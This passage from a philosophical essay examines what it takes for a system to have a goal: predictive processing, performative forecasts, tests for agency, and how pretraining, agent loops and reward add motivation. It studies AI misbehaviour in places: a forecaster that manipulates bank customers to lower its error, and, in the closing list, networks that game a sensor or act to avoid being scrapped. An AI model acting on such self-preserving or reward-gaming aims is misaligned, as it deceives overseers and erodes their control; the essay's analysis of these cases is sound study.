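Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the brain also learns when to act on an error and when to revise the prediction. That may be true, but on their theory this learning must also consist in reducing prediction error. Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that proposals of this general kind are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. In an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing* (2020), Klein adds that correcting errors can take several rounds, like offering a fussy toddler one food after another, and that an animal facing a lion doesn't have time for them. The note concerns how brains work, and a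 slower creature might manage without the separate reward signals that Klein thinks animals need.

Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that the problem is precision itself. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so a prediction strong enough to drive action can't also be a belief that responds to evidence. A man reaching for a mug needs to represent both that his hand is not yet on the mug and that it should be, and a single prediction can't do both. If something knocks his arm off course, he notices and corrects his reach while it is still under way. This counts against the suggestion, made by defenders of the theory, that the brain turns down the signals from a moving limb until the movement is complete.

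Yon and colleagues also cite studies in which people addicted to a drug expected no pleasure from it but still felt a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel a powerful urge to do something they believe will have no effect. Clark might attribute these conflicts to separate predictions at different levels of the brain, one about pleasure and another about what the person will do. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels may not distinguish belief from desire, but they deny that every level could lack the distinction.

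The same problem arises with everyday pessimistic predictions. In Sun and Firestone's example, you are going out for the evening and predict that you will drink too much. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this one should lead you to drink too much. Instead, you take less cash and ask your friends to keep an eye on you. Clark could reply that you really predict a sober evening, but then you would be badly mistaken about what you expect.

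### A desire under another name

The 2015 models avoid most of these objections because they keep preferences separate from other predictions. Junker and colleagues explain that such a model stores what the agent has learned about its surroundings in two tables, A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a third, C. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world that turns out to be entirely blue. The agent learns to expect blue, which is recorded in its A table, but it still prefers red, which remains the preferred outcome in its C table. Junker and colleagues therefore count it as a Humean agent.

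Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer reached a similar conclusion in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022). They distinguish models of how the body moves, which need not contain anything like a desire, from models of how an agent decides. The decision models have no term called "desire", but some of their terms represent what the agent wants and how strongly. This is the best way to reconcile active inference with folk psychology. A "belief" in the equations can be a probability distribution without being a belief in the psychological sense.

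Friston could reply that all three tables contain the same kind of thing. To test whether that matters, suppose the engineer adds the line "the river stays below the wall" to the forecaster's predictions and prevents the system from revising it. She connects the gate so that it moves to reduce any difference between this line and the river's actual height. When the river threatens the wall, the gate opens. If she changes the line to "the river rises above the wall", the gate keeps the river high and the town floods, even though all the other forecasts are as accurate as before.

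The fixed line works well as an instruction but is a poor forecast, since it would stay the same even if the gate jammed and the town flooded. It inclines the system to bring something about, so it is a desire in the broad sense, even though it is stored in a file of predictions. The lizard's 0.95 for warmth is a desire for the same reason.

The challenge would succeed if an agent formed its preferences from evidence, as it does its other beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model of this kind by Sajid and others, in which the agent learns what it prefers by observing which outcomes occur most often. They imagine the agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, notices that it has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, orders more spaghetti, and concludes that it is the kind of agent that enjoys spaghetti. In one of the simulations, agents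 that met obstacles more often than their goal learned to seek out obstacles.

Belief does produce preference in an agent that comes to prefer the outcomes it meets most often. Such an agent isn't much like a person, who may know after one mouthful that she never wants a dish again. Even this agent needs a rule that turns frequent outcomes into preferred ones. With the opposite rule, it would avoid whatever it met most often, and the same evidence that led it to order spaghetti would lead it to order something else.

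Clark may still be right that the brain builds beliefs and desires from the same materials, and that one can gradually turn into the other, as the child's ambition did. That would be an important discovery about desires, and it would count against the view that they are made of something different from beliefs. But it would not show that an accurate picture of the world moves anyone to act, because the predictions that lead to action are the ones the brain does not correct to fit the evidence.

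### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts without being connected to muscles or motors, if people read it and act on it. Suppose a trusted forecasting system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the figure is below 0.3, customers leave their money in the bank, and it fails with a probability of 0.05. If the figure is 0.3 or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with a probability of 0.9.

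A forecast of 0.05 would be accurate, and so would a forecast of 0.9. Studying the bank more closely won't help the system choose, because it already knows what would follow from publishing either figure. The requirement to be accurate doesn't determine which one it should publish, and so doesn't determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

Developers often score a forecast by the square of its distance from what happens, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The expected score for the forecast of 0.05 is

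0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

For the forecast of 0.9 it is

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

A lower score is better, and no other forecast scores below 0.0475. Developers who test many systems on banks like this and keep the ones with the lowest error will tend to keep systems that publish 0.05.

This is good for the bank only because its survival is easier to predict than its failure. If the bank instead failed with a probability of 0.2 after a low forecast and 0.99 after a high one, the accurate forecasts would have expected errors of 0.16 and 0.0099. The same selection would then favour the system that ruins the bank. As in the dark room, the forecaster would get its best score by making the world more predictable.

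Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which calls a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. They distinguish a stable forecast, which is the best one given the outcomes it leads to, from an optimal forecast, which has the lowest error once we take its influence into account, and the two can differ. Suppose customers respond to the forecast gradually, so that a forecast of q makes the bank fail with a probability of 0.2 + 0.5q. A developer who starts with a forecast of 0 finds that 20 per cent of such banks fail, so she changes the forecast to 0.2. Now 30 per cent fail, and she changes it to 0.3. If she carries on, her forecasts approach 0.4, which is stable because a forecast of 0.4 makes 40 per cent of the banks fail. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable forecast if the forecasts' influence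 is weak enough.

But the forecast with the lowest expected error is 0. The expected squared error in this example is 0.2 + 0.1q, which is 0.2 at a forecast of 0 and 0.24 at the stable forecast of 0.4. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise realised error would therefore announce that these banks could not fail, although one in five of them would fail.

Squared error is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting her real probability. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this guarantee generally fails once forecasts affect outcomes. When there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design rules under which the best-scoring report is as close to accurate as they like. They prove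 this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even the two-outcome rules usually score some accurate forecasts better than others, so they can still favour one outcome for the bank.

Another approach is to build predictors that ignore the effects of their own predictions. Abram Demski describes a purely epistemic system as one that adjusts its map to fit the territory, never the reverse. In the original bank example, such a system would take the failures it observed as given and move its forecast towards them. If it started at 0.2, 5 per cent of banks would fail and it would lower its forecast to 0.05. If it started at 0.5, 90 per cent would fail and it would raise its forecast to 0.9. Both of these final forecasts would be accurate, so the system would not move from one to the other.

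The system would still affect the banks, and the direction of the effect would depend on where the system happened to start. Demski therefore does not recommend the design. If many people trusted such a system, it could accidentally produce harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. He would prefer a system that told its users when several forecasts would be accurate and left important choices to them. The bank's regulator could then see both figures and choose the one she prefers, much as the engineer sees the river's height with the gate open and with it shut.

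### Whether the push is a goal

Selecting forecasters for low error can favour the bank's survival without producing a system that has a goal. Suppose developers test a thousand forecasters on the original bank and keep ten, all of which publish 0.05. One of the ten is a table that lists 0.05 next to the bank's name. If customers become more nervous, so that the accurate forecasts are now 0.2 and 0.99, the table will still give 0.05. The developers wanted low error and happened to pick a table that provided it, but the table has no goal of saving the bank or keeping its own error low.

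Another of the ten might predict how customers would react to each possible forecast and publish the one with the lowest expected error. When this system learns that customers have become more nervous, it switches its forecast to 0.99, and the bank almost certainly fails. If it also wrote the paragraph of explanation under the figure, it would choose whatever words made the customers easiest to predict. This system does have a goal, at least in the minimal sense. The goal is low error, and saving or ruining the bank is only a means to it.

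The push towards low error is therefore not itself a goal, but it can lead developers to select a system that has one. The two forecasters have identical records on the original bank, so the developers can't tell them apart by their past scores. They could instead describe the change in the customers to both systems, without retraining either, and see which one adjusts its forecast to take advantage of the change.

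The push also requires that forecasts affect the outcomes used to score them. A system that learns only from records of banks that failed before it existed is not rewarded for influencing customers, because its forecasts cannot change those records. Language models first learn from existing text in this way. Such training could still produce the second forecaster if the system learned to estimate its own influence for some other reason, but scoring it on old records would not reward it for using that influence.

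## What it takes for a system to have a goal

A bank forecaster that changes its figure to keep its error low has a goal by the minimal standard of the previous section. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many other tests, which give different answers even about simple machines.

Four systems are useful for comparing them. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as a room cools and switches on the heating below 20 degrees. The river forecaster is now disconnected from the sluice gate and saves its figures in a file that nobody opens until after the flood season. A chess program chooses moves in a game. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it edit files and run tests. A user has asked it to fix a bug.

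### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Daniel Dennett's test is whether we can predict a system well by working out what it would be rational for it to do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He calls this taking the "intentional stance". List quotes his claim that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. We could instead take the physical stance and calculate the system's behavior from the laws of nature, or take the design stance and assume it will work as its makers intended.

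Dennett himself used the example of a chess program. An opponent who has never seen its code can predict that it will recapture a queen, because that is plainly the best move. Working out the same move from the code by hand would take her far longer than the game.

We could also say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain Dennett's reply to such examples, which is that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Someone who knows that the strip bends and closes a switch can already predict everything the thermostat will do, including what will happen if she holds a match under the strip. Similarly, saying "the forecaster is trying to be accurate" lets us predict no more than saying "its makers designed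 it to be accurate".

The coding agent is more like the chess program. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that such agents divide a task into parts, write and debug code in several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. A person who knows what the user asked for can predict much of this behavior without knowing how a language model works.

But Goldstein and Levinstein also describe features of these agents that make it less clear whether they have goals. The user sets the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Neither seems a strong reason to deny that an agent has a goal. A gardener can have the goal of pruning a hedge even if his employer gave it to him and he will forget it tomorrow. A more troubling feature is that the agent's behaviour depends on its original training, later training, the developer's standing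 instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them, so what looks like a goal may be a collection of separate tendencies.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change what a language model does. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess in one session and writing a poem in another. Another reply is that all the sessions serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The first reply seems more promising, because almost anything a model writes could count as an attempt to please someone. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

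### Dispositions and representations

Robert Stalnaker defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A thermostat technically meets this definition. If someone holds a lit match under its temperature-sensing strip, it "believes" that the room is hot and leaves the heating off, which would help bring the room to the set temperature if the room really were hot.

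We could exclude the thermostat by requiring a system to have several ways of reaching its goal. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps closing its switch, whereas a cold person might light a fire or put on a coat. A coding agent whose testing tool crashes may look for another way to run the tests. But this requirement makes having a goal a matter of degree, and any minimum number of ways would be arbitrary.

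The forecaster isn't disposed to do anything about the river, so by Stalnaker's definition it has no desires about the river. The philosopher Galen Strawson doubted that desire requires such dispositions. He imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who can't act and aren't disposed to, but who care about the weather and hope for sun. If such creatures are possible, the forecaster's inability to move the gate alone doesn't show that it wants nothing. But the Weather Watchers are pleased when the sun comes out, while nothing in the forecaster responds to a dry town as better or worse than a flooded one.

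Some philosophers, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, define belief partly by dispositions to have conscious experiences, along with dispositions to act and reason. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, this view implies that a machine with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experiences would be a borderline case of a believer.

Representationalists look for a goal inside the system. Jerry Fodor's version of this view requires internal states that have meaning, cause behaviour, and mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent with its aims written in a memory file easily meets these conditions, and even has a "language of thought", namely English.

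In the 1970s, Dennett objected to Fodor using the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was accurate and helped to predict the program's play, but nothing in the program stated this aim. The tendency resulted from many other rules working together. A representationalist has to deny that the program had this goal, but can accept that it had the goal of checkmate if its code explicitly tested for checkmate.

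*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that activity in mice's brains tracks how far they have got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If they are right, searching for an inner label such as "cheese" could miss a goal the mouse reliably pursues.

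### Goals that come from learning

Fred Dretske thought that how a system acquired its dispositions matters too. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he held that behaviour is an action when an internal state causes it because the system has learned to use that state as a sign of something. Suppose a bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in front of it. It pecks at some red pellets, finds them tasty, and learns to peck when it is in that state. The state then causes pecking partly because of its connection with red pellets.

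The thermostat's strip also responds to a feature of its surroundings, but an engineer connected it to the switch, and the thermostat learned nothing. Dretske's learning requirement therefore excludes thermostats, as well as a plant he mentions whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that Dretske had not explained why learning should count when evolution and design do not, and excluding these cases doesn't explain it.

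Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it produced a probability for each category when given a picture, and the training procedure then used the correct label to adjust the network. AlexNet developed internal patterns that occurred with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when those patterns occurred. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although few people would say it pursues anything. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but isn't an agent.

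Butlin proposes that an agent must have learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet could not learn this, because its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. A chess program that learns by playing can. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for checkmate and 0 for every other move. For each move a in position s, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow, and after making the move it adjusts the estimate by some fraction of the error

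R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward the program has just received, γ discounts later rewards as before, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move in the next position it faces. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and γ is 0.9. In one game, the program gives up its queen and then checkmates on its next turn. The checkmate has an error of 1, so its estimate rises, and after enough similar games it is close to 1. The queen sacrifice then has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so its estimate rises too, and the program comes to sacrifice its queen because doing so leads to checkmate, even though the sacrifice itself earns no reward.

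Butlin does not count a chess program as an agent, however well it plays, if it only searches through possible moves using rules and values that its programmers wrote, because it has learned nothing. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that learn and also use a model of their environment to look ahead are capable of a further form of agency, beyond the minimal one.

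On Butlin's account, a network can reproduce an agent's moves without being an agent. Suppose engineers record the learning program's move in millions of positions and train a second network to reproduce them, as AlexNet learned to reproduce labels. The copy sacrifices its queen in the same positions and wins the same games. Butlin says only the original is an agent, because the copy's training never depended on where its moves led. He says the original remains an agent even after its training stops and neither network can learn any more.

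Butlin thinks a goal sets a standard by which a system can succeed or fail, and that the system's history determines the standard, much as natural selection makes pumping blood the function of a heart. If the original network loses a game, it has failed at what it learned to do. If the copy loses by faithfully repeating one of the original's mistakes, it has done what its training prepared it to do. This is a good reason to distinguish the two when we ask what counts as a malfunction, but an opponent trying to predict the next move has no reason to care which network is playing.

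In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. When someone uses such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but this did not happen in training. Developers also train many models with rewards, and if those rewards depend on the results of a long series of edits and tests, the model seems to meet his conditions for agency. Whether a coding agent has a goal might therefore depend on how developers trained its model.

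### Desire as reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that to want something is for the brain to treat it as a reward, so that representing it helps produce a learning signal that strengthens whatever led to it. People usually try to get what they want and are usually pleased when they get it, but Schroeder thought these were only effects of the desire. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan defends a similar reward-based theory and argues that it makes desires in machines much less counterintuitive.

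This account avoids the difficulty with the Weather Watchers, because a creature that couldn't act might still have a reward signal that responded to sunshine. The forecaster has no such signal. Its training corrected it when its figures were wrong, but never rewarded it for the river being high or low.

The chess program is harder to classify. While it is learning, checkmate works as a reward. Once its engineers stop the training, the program no longer produces a learning signal, so Schroeder's theory seems to imply that it stops wanting to win, though it plays just as before. Schroeder could reply that the reward system still exists while it is idle, as people's desires do when they sleep. But he couldn't say this if the engineers deleted the reward program, and the play still wouldn't change. His theory may describe how human desires work without helping us predict which machines will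 pursue something.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To test the thermostat, we could replace the heater with an air conditioner on the same switch. As the room got colder, the thermostat would keep the switch on and cool the room further, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would soon turn the air conditioner off.

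*Discovering Agents* represents the test with a two-layer causal diagram. For a mouse looking for cheese, one layer contains ordinary events, such as which way the mouse goes and whether it finds the cheese. The other describes how each event comes about, including how slippery the floor is, where the cheese usually is, and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. An experimenter changes the floor or the cheese's usual place and sees whether the mouse's rule changes. She can also cut off an outcome's further effects, for example by making the cheese no longer feed the mouse. If the mouse still adapts its rule to reach the cheese, it was not pursuing the cheese only as a means to being fed.

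The result of the test depends on what we include in the system and how long we give it. The thermostat fails on its own but passes if we include its engineer, because she would rewire it. Suppose we change the rules of chess so that a player with no legal moves wins. A search program that receives the new rules will immediately play differently. A network whose training has stopped will keep avoiding positions where it has no legal moves, unless we count further training as part of the system. A coding agent can respond to a change in one of its tools only if it can find out about the change.

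The river forecaster fails the test because, even if its saved figures somehow began to affect the river, nothing in its training on old records would lead it to choose figures for that effect. The bank forecaster that worked out how customers would react would pass.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Instead of asking whether a system has a goal, they ask how much better we can predict its actions if we suppose that it is pursuing a particular utility function U than if we suppose that it acts at random. For a single decision among n actions,

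MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n)],

where π_β(a | s) = exp(βU(s, a)) / Σ exp(βU(s, a′)).

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system takes, U(s, a) is the expected utility of that action, and the sum covers all n actions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The policy π_β favours actions with higher utility, more strongly as β increases. It is otherwise as random as possible, which is why the measure has "maximum entropy" in its name. We choose the β whose policy best predicts the system's actions. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and for a series of decisions we add up the terms.

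Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best β makes π_β do so 90 per cent of the time as well. The score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit for wanting cheese and 1 bit for wanting to go left. We can distinguish the two explanations by putting the cheese on each side half the time. A mouse that follows the cheese still scores 1 bit for wanting cheese but now scores 0 for wanting to go left, and a mouse that keeps going left has the opposite scores.

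The score also depends on how hard the goal is. Suppose a mouse faces four doors. If only one has cheese behind it and the mouse always picks that door, it scores 2 bits. If three have cheese behind them and the mouse picks among those three at random, it scores log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, although it always finds cheese. The mouse may want cheese just as much in the second case, but knowing that it does helps us less in predicting which door it will pick.

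### Verdicts on the four systems

Dennett, Butlin, and Goldstein and Levinstein discuss some of the four systems themselves. The other verdicts follow from applying the definitions.

| Test for a goal | Thermostat | River forecaster | Chess program | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: predictable as a rational agent | No | No | Yes | Yes, if stable |
| Stalnaker: disposed to bring something about | Barely | No | Yes | Yes, if stable |
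| Fodor: represents an aim that guides it | No | No | Yes, for checkmate | Yes, if its written aims guide it |
| Butlin: learned to act for later results | No | No | If it learned by playing | If trained on the results of many steps |
| Schroeder: treats something as a reward | No | No | While it is learning | While it is learning from rewards |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts to new effects | Not alone | No | If it can take in new rules | If it can detect the change |
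| MacDermott and colleagues: utility predicts it | Yes, for temperature | Only for accuracy | Yes, if it plays well | As far as the task predicts its actions |

The forecaster has a goal only on the last test, and only if we choose accuracy as the utility function. Its figures can't affect the river, so it scores 0 if the utility function is a high or low river level. They do determine its accuracy, so it scores well on that. But so would any system that reliably forms true beliefs. If that is enough for a goal, speculative knowledge already involves one, though not a goal of affecting the river.

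### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think MacDermott's measure and others like it quantify how well a particular model fits a system, not how much of some property the system has.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve goals that make no difference to the best action. If there is no cheese in the maze, no action is better than any other for getting cheese. If there is a black hole instead, the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes, so an observer can't distinguish a mouse that wants to reach it from one that moves at random. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* includes a proof that a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this covers the black hole depends on how we set up the model and what we mean by "affect".

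They also argue that a goal has no definite description. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or only the protein, or it might want to stop another mouse from eating the cheese. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. These descriptions predict much of the same behaviour, and we can always make them more detailed.

Other difficulties appear when there is more than one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects it to do. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

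Looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem, according to Rajcic and Søgaard, because different internal states can produce the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These programs did no better than chance. But this is weak evidence that the weights contain no sign of the task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the programs they used, and anyone could have told the networks apart by giving them a few examples to sort. The networks were also classifiers, which on Butlin's account have no goals.

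The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a choice of description without depending on anyone's opinion. A passenger walking down a train moves at one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Once we say which we mean, there is a right answer. Similarly, once we specify a utility function, a set of actions and a range of situations, everyone who measures the same mouse correctly will get the same MEG score.

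Experiments can also settle many questions about which description of a goal fits. We can swap the cheese for protein powder, remove the other mouse, or let the tennis player choose between a safe win and a risky win by a larger margin. There will still be some descriptions that no experiment has distinguished, but the same is true of a person's goals. If a woman has never seen goat's cheese, there may be no fact about whether her wish for cheese includes it, but she may still clearly want cheese and not coal.

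This reply fits List's view that success in treating a system as an agent is evidence of its agency but does not define it. On that view, the difficulty of modelling two mice is a fact about our methods. Rajcic and Søgaard partly agree, writing that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. They would also accept the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate. For AI safety, they would prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goal is.

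The reply does not make goals easy to discover. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record of behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a reward and a way of pursuing it. MEG avoids this problem by assuming a fixed relation between utility and action, but as a result it cannot separate a lack of skill from a lack of interest. A beginner at chess would get a low score for wanting to win, however much she wanted it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues that would help. Everitt's group first measures what a system can do, then works out the best it could do with those abilities, and compares this with what it does.

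### From goals to knowledge

Under each of these tests, a system can have excellent knowledge of something and no goal concerning it. But Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate model of its environment, or at least behave in a way that lets us work one out.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see the current state, the rules stay the same, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must accept goals that someone gives it, including goals with many steps. For every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success must be close to the best possible. The model we can extract becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less.

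The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often opening the sluice gate on a day of heavy rain keeps the town dry. She tells the agent to open the gate on 100 such days and to raise a red or blue flag at the start. The agent succeeds if it raises the red flag and the town stays dry on at most k of the days, or if it raises the blue flag and the town stays dry on more than k. A capable agent raises the flag that is more likely to bring success. If it chooses blue when k is below 70 and red when k is 70 or more, the probability that opening the gate keeps the town dry on a given day is about 0.7.

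The investigator learns this without looking inside the agent. She can infer its probabilities from its choices because she set its goals herself. If she knew only its choices, she couldn't fully separate its probabilities from its utilities. "Contain" here means only that the agent's policy determines the 0.7. The agent may have no separate part that stores the number, and it may never have calculated it.

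The result does not hold for agents that only have to reach goals in a single step. To give the town the best chance of being dry today, an agent needs to know that opening the gate is better than shutting it, but not how much better. The thermostat keeps a room warm with almost no information about heat. A system that pursues only one goal may also need much less than a full model.

The theorem doesn't imply that a system with a world model has any goal, because the river forecaster could contain a perfect model and still do nothing. It also doesn't imply that the agent prefers one goal to another, because the same agent would keep the town dry for the shopkeeper or the meadows dry for the farmer.

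The result from Richens and colleagues gives some help to the inspector who opens a machine of unknown purpose. If no model of the river can be worked out from the machine's behaviour, the machine is not the kind of agent they describe. She learns less from finding superb forecasts. Suppose she starts with an even chance that the machine is such an agent, and thinks that four in five machines that are not would contain superb forecasts anyway. Finding them should raise her estimate only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56.

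## Where motivation enters an AI system

Developers build most of today's AI agents by training a language model to predict text, rewarding it for good results, and running it inside a program that carries out the commands it writes. The model already contains a great deal of knowledge after the first step, so we can ask what the other two add.

### A base model and its characters

Training adjusts a base model to fit its data and never changes the data to fit the model so, judged by its direction of fit, the model looks like a pure case of belief.

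Yet the model can continue the words of someone who wants something. If a story opens with a keeper who has sworn to save the town, the model will probably have her open the gate as the river rises. If the story opens with the farmer bribing her, the model will probably have her leave the gate shut. To predict her well, the model has to represent her goal, much as a biographer of Napoleon has to understand his ambition but need not share it.

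A system that only represents a character's goal behaves differently from one that has the goal itself when the character is likely to fail. Suppose a language model is continuing a story about a gatekeeper who is trying to open a gate, and the story has established that she is clumsy and panics in emergencies. A good predictor will probably write that she drops the key in the river, whereas a system with the goal of opening the gate would write that she finds another key. Similarly, a base model continuing the record of a chess game between two beginners should predict their blunders, even if it has learned enough chess to avoid them.

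Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model as part of a simulator that can produce any number of characters. They hold that a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but that the simulator has none of its own, not even simulated ones. On their account, users who provoke a chatbot into making threats have steered it towards one of the many characters in its training text, such as the rejected lover or the rogue computer of science fiction, and have not exposed its true self.

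The simulator doesn't even settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to be thinking of an object and a player tries to guess it. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well because, unlike a person, it didn't pick one at the start. They suggest that a conversation likewise leaves open a range of characters, which each new line narrows.

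They point out that this is easy to change. A program could let the model write "a teapot" in notes that the player can't see. The note would work rather like an intention in Bratman's sense, because it would fix the choice of object and constrain later answers. The game also shows only that the chatbot had not chosen an object. The network could still have some lasting tendency that affects all its characters. The training is better evidence against a hidden goal, because it favours a tendency only if that tendency improves predictions or comes along with something that does.

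Chatbots are harder to describe, because we can often predict their replies only by treating them as knowing things. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac. It said that he married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. Following Dennett, Frankish thinks this justifies attributing a belief about the wedding to the chatbot, although in another trial it answered "Paris".

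A belief about Balzac would not alone lead the chatbot to say anything, so Frankish must also attribute a desire to it. He sees no grounds for saying it wants to inform or help anyone, since it has no needs that this would meet. The simplest desire that fits its behaviour is to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player answers each message as a cooperative human speaker would. He concludes that such systems are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with many beliefs and only one goal.

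Frankish credits people with desires beyond a desire to chat because their talk is connected to everything else they do. A woman who says she wants to save the town may also be running towards the gate. The chatbots he discussed produced only talk. Once a model's output is used to open gates or delete files, his reasoning makes it harder to explain everything the model does by a desire to chat.

### A loop and an instruction

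Suppose the engineer types "Keep the town dry" at the top of a page, adds the latest river levels, and has a base model continue the page as a devoted keeper's log. A program moves the gate according to the log, adds the new readings and runs the model again. She has added a sentence, a connection to the motor and a rule for repeating the process. None of these contains knowledge of rivers, yet the system now opens the gate when the river rises.

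This goal doesn't seem to be the engineer's, because the gate would move in the same way if she were asleep or had typed the instruction only to test the motor. It doesn't seem to be the model's either. If she changed "town" to "meadows", the gate would stay shut in a flood, although no number in the network would have changed.

The character is a better candidate, since the keeper's devotion to the town helps determine which words come next. But she can't move the gate without the program. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a conversation can overwrite the character it began with, so if the log becomes the story of a keeper who has given up, the gate may stop moving even though the instruction is still at the top of the page.

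If we judge by how a system adapts, the goal belongs to the whole system, because only the whole takes in the readings, acts on them and responds to the results. Frankish asks whether the agent is the abstract model, a copy of it running on a server, or the brief activity of a single chat session. The river example suggests that the agent is something as short-lived as the session, because if the engineer runs the program once for the shopkeeper and once for the farmer, two systems with opposite goals will share one model.

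Shanahan and colleagues argue that the distinction between a pretend goal and a real one "starts to look a little moot" once role-play can affect the world, for example through email. This applies to a system playing a keeper. An actor who plays a poisoner uses coloured water, but the engineer's program has no such safeguard and opens the real gate whenever the log contains an instruction to open it.

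### What reward adds

A base model run in a loop does roughly what the character it simulates would do, which may include making mistakes and quitting early. Developers usually want something more reliable, so they train the model further.

Even a small change in how training counts errors can introduce a preference into a forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this standard, an ordinarily trained classifier is not goal-directed, but it would have a preference if its training gave double weight to one class.

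Suppose training counts every flood twice when it corrects the river forecaster. If the real probability of a flood is p, the forecast that minimises the usual logarithmic error is

2p / (1 + p),

so a real probability of 0.2 comes out as 0.33. The forecaster now leans towards warning people. But anyone who knows about the weighting can recover the 0.2, and the forecaster doesn't choose its figures for what they will lead to. It seems more accurate to say that the forecast reflects its developers' preference than that the forecaster has one.

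Reinforcement learning goes further, because it strengthens whatever the system did before a good result. Suppose the engineer trains a network to work the gate and gives it a point for every hour in which a sensor on the high street reads "dry". Very different networks could earn full points:

- One opens the gate when it expects the town to flood.
- One opens the gate when it expects the sensor to get wet.
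- One opens the gate when it expects to lose points.
- One opens the gate because it expects the engineer to scrap networks that score badly, and it aims to stay in use.
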